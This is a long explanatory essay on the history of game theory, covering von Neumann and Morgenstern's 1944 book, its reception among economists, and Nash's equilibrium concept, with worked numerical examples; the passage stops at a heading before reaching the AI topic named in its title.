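# How game theory became a paradigm: the 1944 book, RAND and Cold War patronage, and what the history means for funded theory about AI agents

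## What did the 1944 book contain, and what would it mean for it to become a paradigm?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what all the participants choose. Examples include price wars, auctions, elections and arms races, as well as games like chess and poker, which gave the field its name. Its founding text is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book of more than six hundred pages that Princeton University Press published in 1944. Economists made little use of it at first, and the American military paid for much of the research that followed. Game theory became a standard method in economics only in the 1970s and 1980s, by which time its focus had shifted far from the book's.

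John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian mathematician who taught in Germany before becoming a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1933. He later worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and on early computers. Oskar Morgenstern (1902–1977) was an Austrian economist who came to Princeton from Vienna in 1938. He had already published on a problem in economic forecasting. A firm that wants to predict its rival must predict what the rival predicts about the firm, and it is hard to see where the chain stops. A 1928 paper by von Neumann contained at least some of the mathematics for this problem. In the preface to their 1944 book, the two wrote that they could treat only the simplest economic questions and hoped mainly to show that a rigorous approach existed.

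### Games and strategies

A game in the technical sense has players, actions they can take, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) credits von Neumann with the first clear distinction between two ways of writing a game down.

The extensive form is a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player, or to chance if the next event is a shuffle or a throw of dice, and the payoffs are at the ends of the branches. In chess, White has 20 opening moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so the tree has 421 points after each side has moved once. A full description also records what each player knows at each turn, since a card player cannot see the other hands.

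The normal form converts the tree into a table of the players' strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player does in every situation that can arise. Suppose Ann goes left or right, and Bob sees her move and then goes left or right. Ann has two strategies. Bob has four, because his plan must contain a reply to each of her moves: always left, always right, copy her, or do the opposite. A table with two rows and four columns therefore represents the whole game. If Bob cannot see Ann's move, he has only two strategies, and the table is two by two.

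Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the argument for treating a game as a choice among complete plans from a remark by the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921 to von Neumann's full treatment in 1928. A rational player loses nothing by choosing a complete plan, or strategy, before play begins, because the plan already contains his response to anything he might learn. Nobody has observed anything at that point, so the players choose their strategies independently, even in games where they watch one another's moves throughout.

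Economists had lacked this for a century. In 1838 Augustin Cournot modelled competing producers who each choose an output while taking the others' output as given. His critics found that absurd, because a rival can react. Myerson reads the normal form as an answer to them. A firm that can react has more strategies to choose from, but it still chooses among them independently.

### A zero-sum game solved by hand

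The book's firmest results concern two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins whatever the other loses, so a single table of payoffs can describe the whole game. The table below shows what Column pays Row in a small example.

| | Column's first | Column's second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's first** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row's second** | −1 | 1 |

Row might lose 1 whichever row he picks, so he can guarantee himself no more than −1. Column can guarantee that he loses no more than 1 by playing his second column. These guarantees leave the result undetermined between −1 and 1, and the players' guesses about each other run in a circle. If Column expects the first row, he plays his second column. Row, foreseeing this, switches to his second row. Column then prefers his first column, so Row returns to his first row.

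The solution is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Row plays his first row with probability p. His average winnings are 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if Column plays his first column, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if Column plays his second. The first average rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 2/5, and both averages are then 1/5.

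The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so Column's calculation has the same form. He too plays his first strategy with probability 2/5, and he then pays 1/5 on average whatever Row does. The most Row can guarantee himself now equals the least Column can hold him to, 1/5. Neither has to guess anything about the other, and neither would lose by announcing his probabilities in advance. Row's mixture also makes Column's two strategies equally good for Column. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* states this property for mixed equilibria in general, and using it is usually the quickest way to find one.

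Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 is the statement that the gap always closes. Every finite two-person zero-sum game has a value v. Row has a mixed strategy that wins him at least v on average against anything Column does, and Column has one that costs him at most v on average against anything Row does. If A stands for the table, and x and y for the two players' lists of probabilities,

max over x of min over y of xAy = min over y of max over x of xAy.

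It was not obvious. Borel had seen that players would need to randomise, but according to Forgó he failed to prove the equality and even doubted that it held. Forgó's own example is a penalty kick in which kicker and goalkeeper each choose left, middle or right. With fixed choices the kicker can be sure of 5 goals in ten and the keeper can be sure of conceding no more than 8. With the best mixtures both figures become about 7.2, and the kicker aims at each side about 42 per cent of the time and at the middle about 17 per cent. (Forgó finds these numbers by linear programming, a technique for optimising under linear constraints that dates from 1947.)

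Some games need no randomising. In chess, both players see everything, so one can work backwards from the end and label each position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Robert Aumann's *Lectures on Game Theory* uses this method to prove that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Randomising matters when some information is hidden, as in poker. The contents list that the Mathematical Association of America reproduces shows that the 1944 book gives poker and bluffing more than thirty pages. In the book's analysis, bluffing is part of correct play, because a player who bids high only on good hands lets his opponent infer his hand from his bids.

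Von Neumann stated the theorem as an equality between what two opponents can each guarantee, and Myerson points out that in this form it cannot extend beyond two players with exactly opposed interests. It therefore leaves out most of economics, which concerns trades from which both sides gain. John Nash later found a form that does extend, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

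### Payoffs that can be measured

The fifths in the example came from averaging payoffs, which makes sense only if the payoffs measure how much better one outcome is than another. A theory of mixed strategies therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes. If the 2 in the table were a 5, Row would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but he should then play his first row with probability 1/4, and the value of the game would rise to 1/2.

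Economists of the time mostly denied that anyone could know this. They treated utility, their word for how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, as only a ranking. Von Neumann avoided the objection by treating payoffs as money that players can give one another. Myerson suspects that this was the original reason the book was restricted to zero-sum games with transferable payoffs, though von Neumann probably stayed attached to the restriction because of the minimax theorem.

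The second edition, published in 1947, added an appendix proving that utility can be measured. The first edition had argued for this mostly in words and promised a proof. The proof considers a person who chooses among lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and assumes that the choices obey certain axioms. In the wording of later textbooks, which divide the axioms slightly differently, the person can rank any two lotteries, and the rankings never run in a circle. If one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over the better and the worse is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Replacing a prize in a lottery with another that the person likes equally well leaves the lottery equally good, and replacing it with a better prize improves the lottery. Finally, only the overall probabilities count, so a lottery whose prize is a ticket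 in a second lottery is worth the same as a single lottery that gives the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if he attached a number, called a utility, to each outcome and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the person is indifferent between some middle outcome for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the best (with the worst otherwise), the middle outcome gets 0.7. By substitution, a lottery with an even chance of the middle outcome or the worst is as good as a 35 per cent chance of the best, and its expected utility is also 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the person prefers the larger chance. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, and changing either does not affect the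 probabilities in a game's solution.

The theorem therefore made payoffs measurable without direct access to anyone's thoughts. It gives each person a separate scale, but no basis for adding one person's units to another's. It also applies only to people who obey the axioms. Myerson defends the assumption of rationality as a tool for finding faults in institutions, but grants that experiments regularly find real people violating it. He is puzzled that von Neumann and Morgenstern did so little with the 1947 appendix. They no longer needed money payoffs to justify averaging, so they could have dropped the zero-sum and transferability restrictions, but they kept both.

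### Three players, and how many answers the theory allows

The chapters from the three-person game onward fill about four hundred pages, nearly two thirds of the main text. With three players, two can combine against the third, and von Neumann and Morgenstern made such coalitions the centre of their theory. They took agreements as binding, so these are now called cooperative games, and they reduced each game to a list of what every possible coalition could secure. They used the minimax theorem to work out the list, treating a coalition and everybody outside it as the two sides of a zero-sum game.

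In the simplest case, any two of three players can take a payoff of 1 and divide it between them as they like, while a player alone gets nothing. In the book's version, each player secretly names one of the others, and two who name each other collect from the third. The two games are the same after a change of scale. The chapter *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality* gives a more familiar version, in which three road-repair projects compete for a fixed outside grant under majority voting.

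A possible outcome is a division of the 1 into three shares, none negative. One division *dominates* another if some coalition can secure its members' shares in the first, and every member gets more in the first than in the second. The division (½, ½, 0) dominates equal thirds, because players 1 and 2 both gain and together can take the whole. Player 3 can then offer player 1 a deal at (0.6, 0, 0.4), which dominates (½, ½, 0), and player 2 can respond by offering player 3 (0, ½, ½), which dominates that deal. Every division in this game is dominated by some other, because an undominated one would have to give every pair of players at least 1 between them. Since each player belongs to two pairs, the three shares would have to add up to at least 1½, which is more than the 1 available.

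Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore defined a solution as a set of divisions, called a stable set. No division in the set dominates another in it, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

The three even splits, (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), form such a set. Moving from one of them to another benefits only one player, who cannot enforce the change alone, so none dominates another. In any division outside the set, at most one player has ½ or more, since two such players would make it an even split. At least two players therefore have less than ½, and they both prefer the even split between themselves and can enforce it together. In this appealing solution, two players join up and share equally, and the theory leaves open which two.

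Other stable sets fix player 3's share at some amount c, anything from 0 up to but not including ½, and include every possible division of the remaining 1 − c between players 1 and 2. With c = 0.1, the set contains (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0, 0.9, 0.1) and everything between. Within the set, player 3's share never changes and player 1 gains only what player 2 loses, so no pair gains together. If a division outside the set gives player 3 more than c, players 1 and 2 have less than 1 − c between them, and some division in the set gives both of them more. If it gives player 3 less than c, at least one of the other two has less than 1 − c, and that player and player 3 both prefer some division in the set. (This last step fails at c = ½, which is why c must stay below it.) There is one such stable set for every permitted value of c and each choice of the player whose share is fixed.

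The theory excludes no outcome in the simplest three-player game, in which the players divide 1 among themselves. Any division gives at least one player less than ½, and the set of all divisions that give that player the same share is stable. Every division therefore belongs to some stable set.

The multiplicity did not trouble von Neumann and Morgenstern. Forgó explains that they read each stable set as a standard of behaviour in a society, a convention about who may claim what. They left the choice among conventions, and among the divisions within one, to bargaining skill and outside circumstances. This is a defensible view of how people divide things, but it gives economists little help in predicting a division, because the result depends mostly on the convention, which has to come from outside the theory.

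Von Neumann and Morgenstern worried about whether a stable set always exists. They proved that every three-person game of the kind they studied has one, but found no general proof, and in 1968 William Lucas constructed a ten-person game that has none. The total at stake in his game was not fixed, so it left open the original conjecture that every constant-sum game, where the total is fixed, has a stable set. Nobody had settled that conjecture when Forgó wrote.

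### Dating a paradigm

The word "paradigm" owes its current use to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (no relation to the Princeton game theorist Harold Kuhn). Kuhn later admitted that he had used the word loosely, but two of its senses are useful here. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a research community share, including concepts, standards, and views about which questions are worth asking. In the narrow sense, it is a solved problem that serves as a model. Students of mechanics, for example, work through the inclined plane and the pendulum and learn to see new problems as variations on them. Once a community has such models, most of its members stop arguing about foundations and solve puzzles instead, which Kuhn called normal science.

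A paradigm in this sense belongs to a community, so it cannot be dated from the publication of a book. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, complains that economists write the history of their subject as a line of descent in which each state of the theory produces the next, and leave out the institutions and circumstances behind the work. Some of that criticism applies to Myerson's essay. He is a leading game theorist, and he measures the 1944 book against the theory that replaced it, asking why von Neumann and Morgenstern failed to put their own pieces together correctly. This is illuminating as analysis, but it shows much less about what a reader in 1950 could have done with the book.

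Counting publications would also be a misleading test. The preface to the third edition, in 1953, referred to a bibliography of several hundred titles and to extensive work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the Air Force, but economics was still decades from adopting the theory. Three tests are more demanding. The first is whether the people who use the theory share a solution concept, a rule for which outcomes count as the solution, so that two of them given the same game would look for the same kind of answer. The minimax theorem met this test for two-person zero-sum games from the start, but for all other games the book had only the stable set.

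The second is whether textbooks teach the theory through model problems that students then adapt. The existence of a textbook does not settle this, because a survey can introduce a theory to people who never go on to work with it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote one such survey, *Games and Decisions* (1957), for social scientists who would have found a treatise unreadable, and they acknowledge in the preface that its overall outline parallels that of the 1944 book.

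The last test is whether people who had no part in inventing the theory use it routinely. For example, an economist who studies wage bargaining or bank regulation might write the problem as a game because colleagues and referees expect it. Routine use is probably the hardest of the three for a patron to bring about with money. Funding can produce theorems, conferences and textbooks, but routine use depends on many researchers separately finding that the theory helps with problems they already had.

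## How was the book received between 1944 and 1950?

Reviewers praised the book, but most economists then did very little with the theory of games. Historians have good evidence for both facts, and "cool reception" accurately describes only how little economists used the theory.

### What the reviewers wrote

Doehne and Herfeld report in *How Academic Opinion Leaders Shape Scientific Ideas* that most of the reviews up to 1950 appeared in economics journals, and that most reviewers called the book a groundbreaking achievement. The publisher's blurbs on the bookseller The Nile's page for *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* quote two of these reviews. Leonid Hurwicz, in the *American Economic Review* in 1945, admired the authors' "audacity of vision". Jacob Marschak, in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1946, thought the main achievement was less the concrete results than the introduction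 of the tools of modern logic into economics.

Like Marschak, Carl Kaysen and Richard Stone praised the mathematical apparatus and how widely it might apply. Hurwicz saw a way to derive from axioms the assumptions about decision-making that economists had simply postulated. Doehne and Herfeld point out that the reviewers said much more about technique than about the results on games.

Hurwicz, Marschak, Herbert Simon and the statistician Abraham Wald all reviewed the book favourably. All four had ties to the Cowles Commission, a small institute at the University of Chicago that attracted the most mathematically minded economists of the day, so their reviews are poor evidence of what ordinary economists thought.

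The mathematician Arthur Copeland wrote one of the most quoted reviews, *Theory of games and economic behavior* (Copeland, 1945). He told his fellow mathematicians that posterity might regard the book as one of the major scientific achievements of the half-century if it had succeeded in making economics an exact science.

He also doubted some of the solutions. In the three-player game where any two can combine against the third, he found the stable set of even splits "quite reasonable", but the other stable sets, which fix one player's share in advance, "unnatural and difficult to interpret".

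His next example shows why a reader could not simply discard the unnatural ones. Two players each choose 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each receives ½, and otherwise each loses 1. The game is not zero-sum, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method adds a fictitious third player who pays the real players' winnings and collects their losses. The result is the three-player game again, in which any two players can secure 1 between them. For instance, player 1 and the fictitious player can do this if player 1 chooses 2, since player 1 then loses 1 and the fictitious player collects 2.

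The even-split solution therefore contains coalitions between a real player and the fictitious one. To exclude them, Copeland had to return to a kind of solution he had called unnatural, in which the fictitious player's share is fixed at a loss of 1. That solution doesn't determine how the two real players divide their total of 1. Copeland remarked that economics is "decidedly not zero-sum", so an economist trying to apply the theory would constantly run into problems like this.

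The only economic applications he named were a market with one seller and one buyer, and a market with one seller and two buyers.

### One seller, two buyers and some missing information

Myerson read the reviews by Hurwicz, Kaysen, Marschak, Wald and Stone and found that the market with two buyers was the best practical application any of them could offer.

Suppose, for example, that the seller values an object at 10, the first buyer at 20 and the second buyer at 30. The seller and the first buyer can jointly gain 10 by trading, and the seller and the second buyer can gain 20. All three together can also gain only 20, because there is only one object to sell, and the buyers can gain nothing without the seller. Every stable set for these numbers includes all sales to the second buyer at prices between 20 and 30, as one would expect from open bidding. It also includes some deals at lower prices,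 in which the second buyer pays the first to stay out of the bidding. Economists could already explain the price range without the new theory. The theory added the possibility of collusion, although it does not determine whether the buyers collude or how they split the saving.

In his 1948 version, Stone added that one buyer was willing to pay more for the object, but the other knew much more about the prices of similar objects.

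That should affect how everybody behaves. The ill-informed buyer could learn something from how high the expert will bid, and an expert who realised this might hold back. If the two met to arrange their bids, the expert would have a motive to talk the object down, so the other buyer would have reason not to believe him.

These questions about information cannot arise once the game is reduced to a list of what each coalition can secure. In Myerson's description, people in such a theory choose their friends before they learn anything and then act as a perfectly coordinated union. Two buyers in a coalition automatically pool what the expert knows, so nobody has to decide what to reveal or believe. Stone applied the method as the book taught it, so his analysis left these questions out.

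Myerson has the benefit of hindsight, since economists had no general method for modelling players with different private information until John Harsanyi published one in 1967–68. But his criticism does not depend entirely on later work. The book's own extensive form records what each player knows at every move, so von Neumann and Morgenstern could already represent the expert's advantage. Their method for solving games with three or more players discarded that information.

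### Difficult mathematics and contemptuous authors

The book was hard to read. Copeland noted that it explains all the mathematics it needs beyond algebra and analytic geometry, but he warned that readers without mathematical training would need a great deal of patience. Economists who used mathematics mostly used calculus. They had not been taught topology, axiomatic set theory, mathematical logic or fixed-point methods, which Doehne and Herfeld describe as a substantial barrier. The economists who could have read the book comfortably mostly came later. Debreu, who joined Cowles in 1949, used the number of pages in specialist journals as an index of the size of mathematical economics, and found that it more than doubled every nine years between 1944 and 1977.

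Von Neumann and Morgenstern made little effort to win over the few economists who already knew some mathematics. Weintraub describes Morgenstern as contemptuous of the standard economics of his day and von Neumann as contemptuous of its mathematics. In the book's opening pages, they argued that an economics built on calculus and optimisation was too narrow for any serious problem because it ignored conflict between individuals and groups. They were telling economists who had spent years learning to write markets as optimisation problems that they had learned the wrong thing.

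Morgenstern's diary shows that von Neumann was harsher in private. In an entry for 8 October 1947, Morgenstern recorded von Neumann's opinion that Paul Samuelson, one of the leading mathematical economists of the time, had "murky ideas about stability", was no mathematician, and would not absorb game theory even in thirty years. The economics profession did take about thirty years to absorb it. The entry is little evidence, though, of what economists thought of von Neumann.

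### Why utility came first

The book's difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the staff at Cowles had trained in mathematics, physics or statistics and could follow it. In a 1995 study cited by Doehne and Herfeld, the historians of game theory Mary Ann and Robert Dimand concluded that Cowles was where economists were most likely to take up game theory. Its researchers took up expected utility in those years, but they made no major contribution to game theory itself until Martin Shubik arrived in the 1960s.

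Economists' preference for the appendix seems odd at first, because von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded games as their main contribution, gave them every chapter but the first, and left the proof about utility to the 1947 appendix. Doehne and Herfeld see no obvious reason for the preference, but the state of economics at the time seems to explain it.

Economists were still arguing about whether utility could be measured or only ranked, and the 1947 proof gave those who favoured measurement a new argument. Their opponents had a good reply. A utility of 0.7 shows which gamble a person would accept in place of an outcome, not that the outcome gives him 70 per cent of the satisfaction of the best one. If he dislikes gambling, the figure reflects that dislike as well as how much he likes the outcome. An economist could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that anyone had measured satisfaction.

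Economists could argue about expected utility without learning anything about coalitions. Expected utility also describes one person maximising something, which was how economists already thought, and it gives a definite answer. To use the theory of games for three or more players, they had to change their whole approach, and it produced a large collection of stable sets instead of a single answer. Weintraub reports that the historian Paul Erickson, in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, similarly judged utility to be a key point of entry for economists, whether they liked the theory or not.

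Doehne and Herfeld give much of the credit to Marschak, who directed research at Cowles from 1943 to 1948. They searched the institute's two series of papers for references to the book, including indirect ones such as "von Neumann–Morgenstern utility". The references began with a wave of reviews, stopped for a year, and then rose after 1947. In 1952, 14 of 74 papers referred to the book. Marschak wrote more than half of the papers that referred to it before 1950 but only one of the 14 in 1952, so by then other people had become interested in the book.

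They also mapped who thanked whom in the papers from 1944 to 1955. Marschak was the most central person, closely followed by Tjalling Koopmans, who succeeded him as director. Each received 36 acknowledgments, but Marschak referred to the book in 13 of his 53 papers and Koopmans in only 4 of his 60. This suggests that a director's central position does little to promote an idea unless the director is interested in it.

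The evidence for Marschak's influence is still indirect. Junior researchers have reasons to thank their director whatever he works on, and we can't know what Cowles would have produced without him. A rise after 1947 could reflect the new appendix, but military interest in the theory was also growing in those years. The subjects of the papers are better evidence. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Marschak wrote on how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain, and Wald and Leonard Savage wrote on statistical decisions. Both subjects involve choice under uncertainty, and neither requires the theory of coalitions that fills most of the book.

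### A promissory note

Erickson calls the 1944 book "less a secure achievement than a promissory note". In the passages that Weintraub quotes, Erickson suggests that it appealed to readers because it was a mixed collection of notations, terms, metaphors and results. They could take the pieces they wanted and reinterpret them for their own purposes without accepting the whole system.

This fits what happened at Cowles, and it is a better description than "cool reception", because most economists never studied game theory closely enough to reject it. A small group read the book carefully, admired it, and borrowed the parts that helped with problems they already had. Borrowing of this kind can keep a book in use for a long time without making its main theory anyone's standard method.

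News of the theory spread more widely than its use. Rowland (1946) reviewed the book for *Nature*, and the *New York Times* also covered it, according to LibraryCat's list of the pieces reprinted in the sixtieth-anniversary edition. Rosenblith (1951), who reviewed the book for psychologists, cited a June 1949 article in the business magazine *Fortune* called "A Theory of Strategy". In Sweden, Ruist (1949), in *Spelteori och ekonomiska problem*, introduced economists to strategies by comparing them to a bridge handbook, which is an incomplete strategy because it does not cover every situation. In his notes he refers readers to the book and to reviews by Hurwicz and Marschak, from which an economist daunted by six hundred pages could get the main ideas.

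*The Diffusion of Scientific Innovations*, a citation study by Doehne and Herfeld, covers a longer period. They collected 4,905 publications that cite the book, nearly all from 1984 to 2014, and looked at which works from 1944 to 1970 these publications also cite. They linked two works only if at least three of the later publications cite both and the two works came out no more than five years apart. The resulting network contains 442 works in fields from statistics to psychology and political science.

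Doehne and Herfeld argue that a new idea needs people to develop it and then people to translate it into a particular field's language before specialists there can use it. By their count, 22 people developed the ideas in this case, including Arrow, Savage and John Nash. Their method is weak for judging the early reception because it relies on what authors chose to cite forty or more years later. The study also covers theories of rational choice in general, and they find mathematical game theory curiously underrepresented in the network. It is good evidence that pieces of the book had spread widely by 1970, but it cannot show that many economists were analysing games.

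Hurwicz, at least, seems to have noticed the difference early. In 1953, eight years after his admiring review, he published a paper titled "What Has Happened to the Theory of Games", which appears in the contents list of Edward Elgar's *The Foundations of Game Theory*.

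## What did Nash change, and why did von Neumann think little of it?

John Nash (1928–2015) came to Princeton in September 1948, aged twenty, for a doctorate in mathematics. Within fourteen months he had a solution concept for games with any number of players and in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. He announced it in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), a note of about a page, and developed it in a 27-page thesis, most of which he published as *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, supported him during this work.

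Nash called his solution an equilibrium point, and economists now call it a Nash equilibrium. It is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. Game theorists call any such list of strategies a profile. If s* = (s₁*, …, sₙ*) is the profile and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, the condition is

uᵢ(s₁*, …, sᵢ*, …, sₙ*) ≥ uᵢ(s₁*, …, sᵢ, …, sₙ*) for every player i and every strategy sᵢ open to him.

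On the right-hand side, player i has switched to sᵢ and everyone else has kept the same strategy. The condition does not cover what two players might gain by switching together.

### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

In the small zero-sum game from earlier, Row wins 2 if both players choose their first strategy, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 otherwise. If Row plays his first strategy with probability p and Column plays his first strategy with probability q, each profile is a point (p, q) in a square.

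For each profile, we can find each player's best reply to the other. Row does best with his first strategy if q is above 2/5 and with his second if q is below it. Column wants to avoid a match, so he does best with his second strategy if p is above 2/5 and with his first if p is below it. The best reply to (½, ½) is therefore (1, 0), and if the players keep switching to their best replies, they cycle through the corners of the square.

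At q = 2/5, however, both strategies give Row the same expected payoff, so every p is a best reply. The same holds for Column at p = 2/5. The best replies to (2/5, 2/5) therefore fill the whole square, which includes (2/5, 2/5). In Nash's terms, this profile "counters" itself, so it is an equilibrium.

The 1950 note proves that every finite game has such a profile. The proof uses the mapping from each profile to the set of profiles that are best replies to it. A player who finds two strategies equally good also finds every mixture of them equally good, so each set of best replies is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Payoffs also change continuously with the probabilities, so if a sequence of profiles approaches P, and a sequence of best replies to them approaches Q, then Q is a best reply to P.

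In 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had proved that a mapping of this kind, on a space like the space of mixed strategies, has a fixed point, meaning a point that belongs to the set the mapping assigns to it. A fixed point of the best-reply mapping is an equilibrium, which completes the proof. Nash thanked David Gale, another Princeton mathematician, for suggesting Kakutani's theorem. The argument needs mixed strategies because without them only the four corners of the square would remain, and none of them is a best reply to itself.

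The proof gives no method for finding an equilibrium. Nash pointed out that for two-person zero-sum games it amounts to the minimax theorem. He added that all equilibria give the same payoffs in those games but need not in others.

### Two firms, and what Cournot lacked

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). For a given q₂, the first firm earns most at q₁ = 6 − q₂/2, and the second firm's best reply has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. If only one firm changed its output to 3 or 5, it would earn 15.

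Both firms would prefer to make 3 each, at which the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. But this is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to 3 is 4.5. A firm that switched would earn 20.25, while its rival's earnings would fall to 13.5.

Cournot did this kind of calculation in 1838. He also analysed firms that make complementary ingredients of a single product, and remarked that he was reasoning the same way. Myerson points out that Cournot never stated the method separately from these two markets. He had no general concept of a game or a strategy, so he could not have said that an election has an equilibrium in the same sense as a market. He also had no general proof that equilibria exist.

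Cournot's readers took his equilibrium as the end of a process, and Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, considers this reading basically correct. If the first firm starts at an output of 6, the second replies with 3, the first moves to 4.5, the second to 3.75, and both outputs approach 4. At each step a firm assumes its rival will keep its output fixed, and then the rival changes it. The economist William Fellner attacked the theory for this in 1949. Nash's definition has no steps, so it avoids the criticism but doesn't explain how the firms would reach 4.

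Nash gave two interpretations of an equilibrium in a section of his thesis that he left out of the 1951 paper. In the first, members of large populations play the game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies do best, without needing to understand the game. If their behaviour settles down, they use only best replies, so their average behaviour is an equilibrium. In the second, fully informed players work out a unique rational prediction of how everyone will play. The prediction must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew it would depart from it.

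Giocoli thinks the learning interpretation would have appealed to economists, who wanted to know how markets reach equilibrium, and that they were slower to accept the concept because it was left out. The game theorist Ken Binmore has argued the opposite, that economists were glad to be free of the question. Both claims are hard to test, but the chronology fits Giocoli's better, because economists neglected the published version for decades.

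### Negotiations as moves

Nash's theory assumes that players act without communicating or forming coalitions. But on the last page of the 1951 paper, he proposed extending it to games in which players negotiate, by treating the steps of the negotiation as moves in a larger noncooperative game and looking for that game's equilibria. Without this proposal, his theory would have been a supplement to the 1944 book, for use when people cannot make deals.

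Suppose the two firms can sign a contract to make 3 each, and that a court would enforce it. Each firm first decides whether to sign. If both sign, each earns 18, and if either refuses, they compete as before and earn 16 each. Both signing is an equilibrium. Now suppose instead that the court only fines a firm that breaks the contract. Breaking it raises a firm's earnings from 18 to 20.25, so a fine of 1 would not deter a firm from doing so, but a fine of 3 would. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that all agreements were binding. In Nash's approach, how strongly an agreement binds is one of the rules of the game, and an economist can ask what happens when that rule changes.

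This reduction did more than the existence proof to make the theory extensible. The proof covers only finite games, so it doesn't apply even to the two firms, which can choose any output on a continuous scale. Nash acknowledged that his larger games would also have infinitely many strategies. The reduction gave economists a single method for situations with and without agreements.

Nash's definition of equilibrium also requires neither of von Neumann's restrictions. Payoffs need not sum to zero. The definition applies whether or not players can pay one another, because any payments are treated as moves in the game. Payoffs need not be comparable between people, because each player compares only his own.

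Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that most economists in the 1950s thought the second restriction, the assumption of transferable utility, made cooperative theory virtually useless. He had come to Princeton as an economics student in 1949 and worked alongside Nash. In 1953, he and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley pointed out that cooperative theory could also do without the assumption, although game theorists took much longer to develop that version fully.

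Nash's claim was a research programme rather than a theorem. He reported results for all finite two-person cooperative games, but only for some special games with more players. He also required the model of the negotiation to be "suitable, and convincing", which leaves a great deal to the modeller's judgement.

He published a worked example in 1953. In its simplest form, two players divide 1 by each naming a demand without knowing the other's. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than 1, and otherwise they get nothing. Demands of 0.3 and 0.7 are an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. So is every other pair of demands that adds up to 1.

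Nash chose among these equilibria by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so asking for more raises the risk of getting nothing. An extra 0.01 adds the same risk whichever player asks for it. But it increases a demand of 0.3 by a thirtieth and a demand of 0.7 by only a seventieth, so the player with the smaller demand has more reason to take the risk. Gain and risk can balance for both players only when their demands are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach one half each.

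In general, this procedure selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains. Nash had already derived the same formula in a different way, in a bargaining paper he began as an undergraduate. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists the four conditions from which he started. The agreement must not depend on the units used to measure either player's utility, must leave no joint gain unused, must treat players in identical positions alike, and must stay the same if options the players would not have chosen are removed. Only the product formula satisfies all four. The match between the two derivations was early evidence that the programme could work, at least for two players.

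Nash seems to have taken the same view of agreements in his spare time. He, Shubik, Shapley and two other Princeton mathematicians, Melvin Hausner and John McCarthy, invented a game called "So Long, Sucker", in which a player has to form a coalition to win and then betray his partner. Shubik recalled Nash betraying McCarthy, who was furious and used his few remaining moves to punish him. Nash said McCarthy had no reason to be annoyed, since he could have predicted the betrayal with a little calculation.

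### The evidence for von Neumann's dismissal

The best-known account of von Neumann's reaction comes from *A Beautiful Mind*, Sylvia Nasar's 1998 biography of Nash, and is quoted in *John Nash and the theory of games* (Baker, 2015). Nash visits von Neumann in his office and begins to describe his proof. After Nash's first few disjointed sentences, von Neumann interrupts, jumps ahead to the conclusion and says, "That's trivial, you know. That's just a fixed point theorem."

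Prisner writes in *Princeton in 1950* that Nasar based this account on an interview with Harold Kuhn, who had been a graduate student with Nash. The conversation was between Nash and von Neumann, so Kuhn presumably heard about it from Nash. Von Neumann died in 1957, and Myerson notes that Nash chose not to cooperate with the biography. The words reached print almost half a century after the meeting, probably at third hand, so they may be accurate but can't be relied on as an exact record.

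Shubik's evidence is better because he took part in the conversation he describes. On a train from New York to Princeton in about 1952, he suggested to von Neumann that Nash's equilibrium might be valuable in economics. Von Neumann replied that he did not particularly like it and that a cooperative theory made more social sense. Shubik also wrote this down decades later, and says he cannot verify the date. But Kuhn said at the 1994 seminar that von Neumann and Morgenstern had criticised Nash's theory publicly on several occasions. The one piece of evidence from the time is the preface to the 1953 edition of their book, which mentions Nash's work only in a brief reference that Myerson calls perfunctory.

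If von Neumann did call the result trivial, he had a point about the proof, which was a short application of familiar mathematics. He had used fixed-point methods himself in the 1930s, and Kakutani's theorem generalised techniques he had developed for economic models. The remark was not about the definition or the programme, which were the more original part of Nash's work.

### Von Neumann's side

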